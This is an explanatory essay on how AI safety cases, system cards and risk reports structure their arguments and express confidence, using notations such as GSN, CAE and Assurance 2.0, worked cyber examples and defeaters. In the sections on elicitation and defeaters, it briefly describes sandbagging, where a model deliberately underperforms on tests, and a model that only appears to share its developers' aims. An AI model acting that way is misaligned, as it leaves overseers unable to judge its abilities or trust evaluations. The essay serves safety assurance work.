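# How AI safety cases, system cards and evaluation reports convey their arguments and their uncertainty

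## The documents, their readers and what they have to convey

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish long documents about the dangers of those models, and so do some of the outside organisations that test them. There are four types. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A system card is published with a model and covers the developer's tests, safeguards and risk judgements. In a risk report, a developer goes beyond listing test results and argues how large a given risk from its models is. An evaluation report describes one test or set of tests of a model and is written by the developer or an outside body. People use all four to decide whether to release a model, and on what terms.

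### Safety cases, from reactors to AI

The safety case is the oldest of the four by decades. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance for its project teams defines it, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular application in a particular environment. A safety case for a chatbot behind content filters therefore does not cover the same model once someone has copied it and removed the filters.

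A safety case differs from a collection of test results in having an argument. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the UK's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, repeats the safety engineer Tim Kelly's point that argument without evidence is unfounded and "evidence without argument is unexplained", however much evidence there is. An aircraft's operator also has to show that it is safe, because safety is not presumed.

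Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required safety cases. In 1988, a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha offshore oil platform and killed 167 people, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. The older approach was to write specific rules after each accident, but the rules fell behind the technology. A safety case regime instead requires the operator, who knows the system, to argue that it is safe.

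Aviation uses safety cases in two forms. In commercial flying, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do not, so one operator owns a single case that covers the machine, the people and the environment. By that reasoning, a general-purpose AI model is closer to a military aircraft, because people use it in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

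Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, were among the first to work out how safety cases would apply to the most capable general-purpose models. In their scheme, the developer writes the case before a go/no-go decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. They concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, though practitioners mostly think they do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

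In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases are mostly made at release, from tests on a finished model. In older industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. The engineers point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that begin before a system exists, but their main example is deployment, so the objection has force.

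The distinction in defence between a safety case and a safety case report also applies to AI. The safety case is the whole argument with all its supporting evidence, down to the individual test reports, and the safety case report is a summary of it. The full body of evidence for a complex system can be vast, so a busy decision-maker will usually read the summary.

### System cards, risk reports and evaluation reports

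A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, and by then it has already used the test results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluations inform rounds of testing and fixing before the developer decides on release. The published card is for customers, researchers, journalists and others who have to judge whether that decision was sound, though details of how the company got its results can be scant.

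Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Claude developer's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some that only staff can use. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After that, the company sends the report to the board and publishes a redacted version. The report must give an estimate, for each threat, of the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall.

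These reports grew out of something close to a safety case. An earlier version of the policy required an "affirmative case" on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) once a model passed a set level of ability at automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed that level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for models clearly beyond the previous one. Two weeks later a rewritten policy made risk reports a standing requirement.

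Evaluation reports supply evidence for the other three documents. The first reader of an outside evaluator's report is often the developer, which can still fix the model or delay its release. Some evaluators also publish their reports in full. A report's usefulness depends heavily on the evaluator's access to the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release but got four, NPR reported, citing the group's own disclosure. According to the reporting standard used for that disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

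### Three things a reader needs

A reader of any of these documents has to learn which claims depend on which, how strongly the evidence supports each claim, and how confident the authors are in the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues ask for all of this in their template: a hierarchy of claims, a detailed explanation of how the developer produced the evidence, and the developer's level of confidence in each claim and overall.

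An invented example shows what happens when one of them is missing. A developer wants to release a model and reports that it solved none of 20 network-intrusion tasks and that a filter blocked 97 of 100 harmful requests. The main claim, which is the conclusion the document argues for, is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Then somebody discovers that the filter test was faulty.

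Listing the two facts as bullet points doesn't show whether either fact is enough by itself or the claim needs both. If either is enough, the release can go ahead, because the model still failed the tasks. If the claim needs both, the release has to wait.

Even if the authors meant that either would do, the board still needs to know how the testers arrived at zero out of 20. The result would be a reason to release the model if specialists had spent three weeks trying to bring out its best performance, but little reason if the testers had spent one afternoon on default settings. Even if the testing was good, the board also needs to know how sure the authors are of the main claim, which the test results can't show. A board that insists on being 95% sure will release the model if the authors are 97% sure and hold it back if they are 75% sure.

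The bullet points can be read as joint support, where every sub-claim (a claim offered in support of the one above it) must be true for the claim above to follow, or as alternative support, where any one sub-claim would be enough.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a cyber case that uses joint support. The case's main claim, that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two sub-claims. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Refuting either sub-claim removes the support for the main claim. Diagrams and other notations can show whether support is joint or alternative, while ordinary prose often indicates this only with a conjunction.

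Outside reviewers sometimes criticize the support for a conclusion without judging the conclusion itself. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk could still be very low, but a reader who looked only at the rating would miss the disagreement.

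### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

Many safety claims are about probability. In the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. When a developer claims to be below that threshold, the probability in the claim is separate from the developer's confidence that the claim is true, and the two are easy to confuse.

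Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to separate a claim from the confidence in it. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, but one in 20 of the forecaster's past predictions of sun was wrong. If past performance is a guide, the forecaster should say that tomorrow will be sunny and that they are 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting rather than the weather. The analogy is slightly loose because "sunny all day" has no number in it. A closer match would be a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at no more than 10% and is 95% confident that this ceiling is right.

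Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence prove true. A forecaster who claims 95% confidence is well calibrated if right 19 times in 20, and overconfident if right only 14 times in 20. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they soon learn whether each forecast was right. A safety case for a new AI model has no comparable run of past cases behind it, so a figure of 95% in one is a judgement without a track record. If the harm in question is a rare catastrophe, a year without one would be unsurprising even if the argument were bad.

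Both numbers feed into what a decision-maker should believe. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability of safety in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it, and leave the function open. For the chance of harm, ordinary probability theory suggests one way to fill it in, with *c* as the confidence that the claim is true:

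chance of harm = *c* × (chance if the claim is true) + (1 − *c*) × (chance if the claim is false)

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of the 1,000-death event is just under one in ten million per year. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chance is one in a thousand if the developer is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or roughly 0.00005 per year. That is one in 20,000, about 500 times the figure in the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the developer is wrong. A reader who does not know how confident the developer is therefore learns little from a very small probability in a claim.

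In some older industries, engineers can support a claim about probability indirectly by following a standard. Makers of aircraft software, for example, follow DO-178C, which sets how much rigour each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, as Barrett and colleagues note, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

A developer can therefore choose how strong a claim to make. It could claim that the system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of cyber harm exceeding a given financial loss or number of deaths is at most a stated percentage. The same evidence can justify more confidence in the second claim because it is weaker.

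A report's wording has to distinguish the level of risk from confidence in that level, because the two call for different responses. "We believe this model poses no cyber risk, but we are only about 60% sure" is a reason to do more testing. "We are 95% confident that the chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year is below 2%" raises the question of whether 2% is acceptable, and further testing may not change much. If a report shortens both to "we assess the risk as low", the reader can no longer tell whether to call for more testing or discuss whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's overall rating in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, "very low but not negligible", gives a level of risk but, when quoted alone, leaves out how sure the company is of that level.

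Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, changed one risk rating and expressed less confidence in another. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. It rated the risk from automated research "low", a label that doesn't show that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but was less sure than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered further gains in ability.

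## How safety cases show which claims rest on which

A rating such as "low" is the conclusion of an argument, and readers need to see the steps before it to check it. Safety engineers lay out those steps as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Much of their vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue outside mathematics.

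### Toulmin's model of argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin divided an argument into six elements. Suppose a developer's model solves none of 20 network-intrusion tasks, and the developer concludes that the model can't help attackers break into networks. The conclusion is the claim, and the test result is the data. The warrant is the rule that links the data to the claim, in this case that a model that could help attackers would have solved at least some of the tasks. The backing is the reason to trust the warrant, such as a trial in which people of known skill attempted the same tasks. The qualifier is a word like "probably" that limits the strength of the claim. The rebuttal is a condition under which the claim would fail, such as the testers never giving the model the tools that a real attacker would.

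Writers often leave out the warrant because it seems obvious to them, but in a test report it may be the weakest part of the argument. Readers can agree that the score was zero and still disagree about whether 20 puzzles resemble an attack on a power company. Both main notations for safety cases have a place for the warrant, though an author can leave it empty.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the 1990s. Volunteers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, maintain it and publish its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). According to 2014 figures that Feakins and colleagues cite, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

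A GSN diagram has six kinds of box. A goal is a claim, such as "releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". A strategy explains how the author breaks a goal into the goals below it, for instance by addressing each type of attacker in turn. A solution refers to evidence outside the diagram, such as a test report. Context defines terms and states the conditions under which the argument applies, for example that the company runs the model on its own servers and nobody else has a copy. A justification gives the reason for choosing a strategy, such as that the list of attackers comes from a government threat assessment. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support.

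An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "nobody has stolen the model". Adelard, a British firm that makes safety-case software, explains that an assumption can mark uncertainty or a claim that another party deals with.

One type of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links it to context, assumptions and justifications. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a software maker's manual, lists a direct link from one goal to another as permitted, so an author can skip the strategy box. The reader then sees that the lower goal supports the upper one but has to guess why.

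### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is an observation, or a document that records one. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of sub-claims, supports the claim above it.

Traditionally, authors could give an argument step any shape they liked. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a stricter method for building and checking safety cases, in which authors choose from five standard blocks:

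- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one claim for each type of attack.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. "The model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model failed a set of tests of that skill".
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "unacceptable" into a number of deaths or dollars.
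- Calculation works out one quantity from others, such as a total delay from the delay at each stage.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence directly to a claim, at the bottom of the tree.

Each block can carry a side-claim, which states why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. For a decomposition, the side-claim is usually that nothing is missing from the list. For a substitution, it is that the two things are alike in the ways that matter. Barrett and colleagues call such a side-claim a "warrant clause", borrowing "warrant" from Toulmin.

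*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends introducing evidence in two steps, with a lower claim about "something measured" supporting a higher claim about "something useful". For example, the lower claim might be that a model solved none of 20 tasks, and the higher claim that it cannot find flaws in real software. A reviewer can then accept the measurement and reject the conclusion drawn from it, which is hard to do when one sentence contains both.

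An arrow alone doesn't show whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that in some early safety cases, the lines meant only that the author had divided the case into parts. Their own method requires every sub-claim under a step to be true, as well as the side-claim. Authors who don't follow that rule have to say which they mean in the strategy or argument box.

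### From the main claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used CAE to set out a cyber safety case for a hypothetical model. They chose CAE over GSN because they thought it would be easier for newcomers to read. They make an inability argument, which claims that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. A developer whose model does well on the capability tests would need a different argument, for example that its safeguards work.

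Each claim's number shows its level. C1.1 is the main claim, that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, and Barrett and colleagues took it from this template. Goemans and colleagues also sketch the level above, where a full safety case would need separate branches for other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The side-claim at that level is that the developer has found all the major dangers and that the risks are acceptable both individually and in total.

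C1.1 rests on two sub-claims, one about conventional attacks (C2.1) and one about novel ones (C2.2). The developer can list known attacks and test for them, but can't do that for attacks nobody has thought of.

The conventional branch continues through risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software flaws to attack critical national infrastructure. The system "uplifts" this person if it raises their performance to that of the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice.

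The developer tests for that with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. The branch ends in a leaf claim, a sub-claim that evidence supports directly. Here the leaf claim is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline, and the evidence is the test result and a second review of it.

Five steps separate the main claim from that score:

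| Step down the tree | Claims at the lower level | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1.1 to C2.1 and C2.2 | No uplift in conventional attacks; no risk of novel ones | The two types cover all cyberattacks | None; true by definition |
| C2.1 to C3.1 and its siblings | No uplift in each risk model | The developer chose the right risk models | Outside risk modelling or review |
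| C3.1 to C4.1 and C4.2 | Scores within the limit for finding flaws and for exploiting them | The tasks and limits are adequate stand-ins for real attacks | Experiments and expert judgement, plus an assumption that nothing else about the tasks matters |
| C4.1 to C6.1 and its siblings | Scores within the limit in each test set-up | The set-ups suit the risk model | Expert judgement |
| C6.1 to C7.1 | No score above the apprentice baseline | The testers brought out the model's abilities | Arguments against two ways of failing, plus an assumption that there are no others |

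A board that reads only the score misses the third column. Three of the side-claims also rest on an assumption without evidence, which the template labels as such. The assumption at the top is harmless, because "novel" just means "not conventional". The one at the bottom matters much more. It concerns elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Goemans and colleagues list two ways elicitation can fail: the testers don't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). If there is a third way, the main claim could be false even if the score is accurate.

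### The seven-day shutdown

The template has no further sub-claims under C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It lists three pieces of evidence for C2.2: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case when one appears, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part of the tree with details they call hypothetical.

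In this version, one new sub-claim, C2.2.1, is that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the model offline takes at most seven days. Another, C2.2.3, is that an AI-enabled novel attack can do at most $1 billion of harm in seven days. If both are true, the company can shut the model down before the harm exceeds $1 billion.

C2.2.1 has three leaf claims:

- C2.2.1.1: monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
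- C2.2.1.2: the company updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- C2.2.1.3: the company takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The three activities' time limits of one, five and one days add up to seven days. Barrett and colleagues treat this step as a decomposition, although the arithmetic would also fit a calculation block. Either way, the total depends on side-claim W2.2.1, that the company carries out the three activities in sequence with no delay between them. Suppose monitoring detects an attack on day one and staff finish the revised case on day six. If executives don't meet to declare the main claim false until day eight, the model goes offline on day nine, and the company misses the seven-day limit even though each team met its own deadline.

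Every leaf claim also has its own evidence and side-claim. For C2.2.1.3, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. A reviewer might doubt that, because executives may not follow the protocol when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money. The fragment can fail in seven places: W2.2.1, and the evidence and side-claim for each leaf claim. Barrett and colleagues give each of the seven a probability.

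The safety case supports C2.2.3 with a substitution. It uses the measured claim that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection to support the claim that an AI-enabled one won't either. The side-claim refers to a theory, kept outside the safety case, of why past losses are a guide to future ones. A reader who thinks AI could make attacks spread faster than before can see that their objection is to this side-claim.

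### Whether every step should be deductive

A step in the argument is deductive if the upper claim has to be true when everything below it is true, and inductive if the statements below only make the upper claim likely. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 treats confidence in a conclusion as depending on confidence in the premises and on the validity of the inference. Engineers disagree about whether some of the doubt may stay in the inference or all of it should go into the premises.

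In lecture slides, Rushby (2017) called the overall argument of a safety case inductive. The evidence can strongly suggest the main claim but not prove it, because the world is uncertain, engineers know even their own systems imperfectly, and their tools and reasoning can be faulty. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby said each step should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". The two positions are compatible, because a deductive argument from uncertain premises still has an uncertain conclusion.

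Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an inductive step, in which the sub-claims merely suggest the claim above, can hide a safety flaw. They argue that in such a step either the reasoning is fallacious or a sub-claim is missing. A reviewer can look for the missing sub-claim by asking how the upper claim could be false while everything below it was true.

In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. The word "unlikely" makes this step inductive. Making it deductive would require a side-claim such as "any system that would help an experienced attacker would also help a technical non-expert". Once written down, that claim looks doubtful, because a model might find one obscure flaw for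 an expert who can do the rest but fail to get a beginner through a whole attack.

Readers can see from the deductive version what they would have to believe to agree with the step, whereas from the inductive version they learn only that the authors found it reasonable.

Deductive steps are also easier to check. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues recommend only two rules of inference. One joins several true statements with "and". The other, *modus ponens*, derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Software can then check the form of the argument by confirming that the tree is connected, has one main claim, and has no unfinished branches. People still have to judge whether the premises are true.

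Philosophers who thought this approach misrepresented informal argument named it "natural language deductivism" as a put-down. Bloomfield and Rushby write that they adopt the label "with pride". Toulmin would probably have sided with the critics, because he thought formal logic was the wrong standard for most practical arguments. A deductive step also has no room for his qualifier, since "probably" can appear inside a premise but can't qualify the inference from the premises to the claim.

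In practice, the missing side-claim may be one that nobody can support. The template's assumption about elicitation is an example. Writing "we have identified all key sources of failure" makes the step valid, but no amount of evidence could fully establish that claim. If inductive steps are allowed, an author could instead write "we know of two sources and have dealt with both, so the score is probably accurate", which is arguably more candid.

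For steps that are not yet deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim, "something missing here". It has no evidence under it, so it stays in the tree as a reminder of the gap. This works if readers look for unsupported side-claims and take them as warnings. Someone who only glances at the tree may notice the doubt more easily in the inductive version, where "probably" is next to the conclusion.

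### Two objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues point out that, in the original template, evidence supports claim C2.2 with no argument in between. They think this misses a core purpose of the notation, which is to explain through argument why the evidence justifies the claim.

Evidence may support a claim directly. CAE has a block for this, and in Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example, the lowest goals rest directly on solutions. But such claims are supposed to be narrow. Goemans and colleagues themselves write that authors must refine claims until evidence can substantiate them, and "the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" is still far too broad. Monitoring and shutdown plans concern what the company will do once a novel attack has begun, so they can't show that there won't be one.

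Goemans and colleagues argue in their prose, but not in the tree, that a developer can't test for attacks nobody has foreseen, so it has to watch for them and respond. When Barrett and colleagues added this argument to the tree, they ended up with a weaker claim, that the company would stop a novel attack before it caused $1 billion of damage. The objection is therefore right and concerns the substance of the safety case, since leaving the argument out of the tree hid the difference between "no risk" and "limited damage".

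Their wider complaint, that AI safety cases justify a finished system and neglect its development, is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby use figures from aviation to help explain why development matters so much. A critical failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. They would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

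Regulators can certify airliners anyway because they know how engineers designed and checked the software. If that knowledge makes them, say, 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, a test without failures lets them expect about ten times as many further failure-free hours as the test lasted. Without evidence from development, no feasible amount of testing would be enough to justify certification.

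Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to produce evidence of this type. For example, a company could filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, or its managers could consider, before building a new kind of model, whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. Their GSN example starts from the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and addresses two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Under these hazards, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and other industries, a justification that fails if the researchers adopt the name without the methods.

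Goemans and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They deliberately limited their template to deployment decisions, wrote that training decisions also need assurance, and said that the template does not guarantee safety. Buhl and colleagues called their sketch illustrative and did not claim that such a case would be sufficient. Both groups acknowledged the limits of their work, but the evidence from development is still missing.

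A better reply, at least for inability arguments, is that aviation engineers can rely on a design's history because they understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence needs "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and AI developers don't have that for their most capable models. They couldn't learn from a record of the training process which abilities a model ended up with, so testing the finished model is the more direct way to find out. But if developers can't draw confidence from the design, they lack what keeps aircraft testing to a feasible length. Evidence such as data filtering can add to the test results, but nobody has shown that it can do as much for AI as design evidence does for aircraft.

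### Faults that a tidy tree can hide

A tree can follow every rule of its notation and still be wrong, and a common cause is a word that changes meaning between the top and the bottom. Barrett and colleagues warn that "uplift" may have a stricter meaning near the top of a safety case than near the bottom. In the cyber template, C2.1 states that the system would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting, which a board member could easily take to mean that it gives them no help. Lower down, uplift means reaching the next tier of skill. By that definition, a non-expert who gets noticeably better but stays below the apprentice level has had no uplift, and neither has an attacker who can suddenly carry out the same simple attack a thousand times a day. Goemans and colleagues say that future work should cover the scale and frequency of attacks.

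The seven days in the expanded fragment have a similar problem. The shutdown deadline allows one day for detecting the attack, but the record of past losses covers the seven days after detection, so it leaves out any damage done before then. Both claims contain the words "seven days", so a reader who checks only that the words match will miss this difference.

Goemans and colleagues deliberately left "unacceptable" without a numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to one, and a number would have made the method look more rigorous than it is. They also assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account. Two readers can therefore accept every step of the tree and still disagree about the main claim because one would tolerate ten times as much damage as the other.

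Even a claim that sounds factual can be too loose. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a safety case with the claim that a system has "passed N tests". Nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. They replaced the claim with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", which an unreliable system would struggle to satisfy.

Missing sub-claims are harder to spot. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby include the sub-claim that the software the engineers tested is the software they will use. An AI developer that keeps training its model after the tests would need the same sub-claim, but a tree without it would look just as complete. Barrett and colleagues admit that their fragment considers only financial harm. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals could kill people while causing less than $1 billion in financial harm. Goemans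 and colleagues think uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases, because the models are opaque and people can use them in so many ways.

Circular reasoning can escape notice when the people who produced the evidence assumed the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues describe a test that supports a claim that AI systems lack an ability, although its designers assumed this from the start. For example, testers who are sure that a model can't write working attack code might try a few simple prompts, get poor results and stop. The low score then goes into the safety case as evidence that the model can't write such code. The diagram shows no loop because it leaves out the testers' assumption, so a reviewer would find the circularity only by reading how they ran the test.

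Two branches can also depend on the same piece of evidence. In the cyber template, the developer trains the model further on examples of successful attacks and then tests it again. The result supports both the claim that the testers tried hard enough and the claim that the model was not sandbagging. If the examples were poor, both claims lose that support, and a reader who counts them as independent will overestimate how well the evidence backs the score.

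## How doubts and counter-arguments are recorded

Safety engineers attach objections directly to a safety case's argument tree. They call these objections defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. For example, a reviewer might notice that two branches of the tree rest on the same test. If the reviewer put that objection in an email instead, the next person to read the tree wouldn't see it.

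### What a defeater can attack

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. In the earlier example, a developer's model solved none of 20 network-intrusion tasks, and the developer concluded that the model can't help attackers break into networks.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an outside researcher gets the same model to break into a practice network.
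- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the scoring software had a bug and counted correct answers as failures.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow even from good evidence. For example, the model worked alone in the test, whereas a real attacker would work alongside it and correct its mistakes.

The researcher's break-in suggests that the model is dangerous. The bug and the missing human partner show only that the developer doesn't yet have a good reason to call it safe. The developer can fix the bug and run the test again, but repeating the test without a skilled partner won't show how the model performs with one.

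Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is an undercutting defeater, though it is harder to classify because people might call the score unreliable. The score accurately records what the model did, but the inference from the score to the model's ability fails.

### Counting the doubts that are gone

Some engineers build the whole safety argument by refuting doubts, a method called eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim "the system is unsafe", list everything that could make it true, and try to refute each item. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recount in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*.

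Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. A faulty bulb, switch or wire would stop it working, so the electrician has to rule out all three. They also need a reason to believe that nothing else could be wrong, which is the problem of completeness.

Goodenough and his co-authors report confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Eliminating eight of ten identified doubts, for example, gives 8|10. They call this a Baconian probability, although it isn't a probability in the usual sense. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that confidence is supposed to grow as people list and resolve reasons for doubt, but the method doesn't define by how much.

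A score of 8|10 means that eight of ten identified doubts have been eliminated, not that the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The two open doubts could differ greatly in importance, as a vague definition and a stolen copy of the model do. An author could also split one of them into three narrower doubts and get 8|12 without anyone learning anything new. A team that looked for an afternoon, found four doubts and eliminated them all would report 4|4. A team that looked for months, found 60 and eliminated 57 would report 57|60, which looks worse even though its argument is probably better tested. The count is a useful record of progress on a known list, provided that readers can see the list.

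### Refuted, sustained or accepted

Assurance 2.0, the method behind the five standard blocks, keeps the argument for safety as the main tree and attaches defeaters to it. Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer point one at any part of the tree. It can start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific counter-claim with an argument of its own underneath. There are three possible outcomes:

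- The investigators refute the defeater by showing that it is mistaken. The main argument stands, and the authors can keep the exchange on file for later readers with the same worry.
- They sustain it by showing that it is right. The authors then have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too.
- The authors accept the flaw as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable.

In the example of the light, a reviewer objects that the bulb, switch and wiring may work now but soon fail. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-life LED but has no similar evidence for the switch or wiring, so the objection remains open. Because of the objection, the authors realize that the claim "the light is OK" was too vague and rewrite it to say how long the light has to keep working.

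### How one open doubt reaches the top

Each claim in the tree has the value true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that relies on that claim.

Barrett and colleagues attach one to their seven-day shutdown argument, for the doubt about whether the company would follow its emergency protocol under pressure. Suppose that everything else in the tree is in order:

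| Claim | Status while the defeater is open |
|---|---|
| W2.2.1.3: the test was representative of real conditions | Unsupported |
| C2.2.1.3: the company takes the system offline within one day | Unsupported |
| C2.2.1: detection and shutdown take at most seven days | Unsupported |
| C2.2: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks | Unsupported |
| C1.1: deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported |
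| C2.1: no uplift in conventional attacks | True |

The whole case is open because of one doubt about how executives would behave. The rule is deliberately blunt. Even a doubt that nobody has investigated leaves the case open, so a hundred good test results can't outweigh one unanswered objection. The drawback is that a minor objection and a fatal one produce the same mark at the top, so a board member who sees "unsupported" has to follow the tree down to find out how serious the objection is.

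"Unsupported" is also different from "false". Suppose the investigators establish that shutting down the model takes two days, which makes C2.2.1.3 false. The company might still meet the seven-day limit if its monitoring detects attacks within hours. Concluding that a claim is false because one of its supports is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The rules make an exception for "exact" defeaters, which state the direct opposite of the claim they target, so if one is true, its target is false.

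The software for Assurance 2.0 treats every step of an argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, which is a recorded objection. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick off each step, because a defeater records the reason for the objection. But when a step has no defeater, readers cannot tell whether anyone checked it. A tick with the reviewer's name beside it would at least show them that someone had.

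Goal Structuring Notation has a similar extension, in which a challenge can point at an arrow as well as a box, and a large X marks a refuted goal. Experts decide how much of the argument a challenge affects. Authors choose whether to show the challenges in the final version, so a published tree without any may have had many in earlier drafts.

### Doubts that remain

Assurance 2.0 has three categories of residual doubt, to which Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt:

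- Deductiveness doubt concerns an inductive step, such as the one from "we dealt with both known ways the test could fail" to "the score is probably accurate".
- Evidential doubt concerns the evidence. Because the authors have already weighed each item, what remains is typically a small weakness that many items share, such as one grading program that scored every test.
- Interior doubt concerns a step that is logically valid but may be wrong for the actual setting. "If the company takes the model offline, the attack ends" is no help if the attackers have already saved the code that the model wrote for them.
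- Contextual doubt comes from conditions outside the developer's control, for example if criminals acquire a new tool that makes the model's help more valuable.

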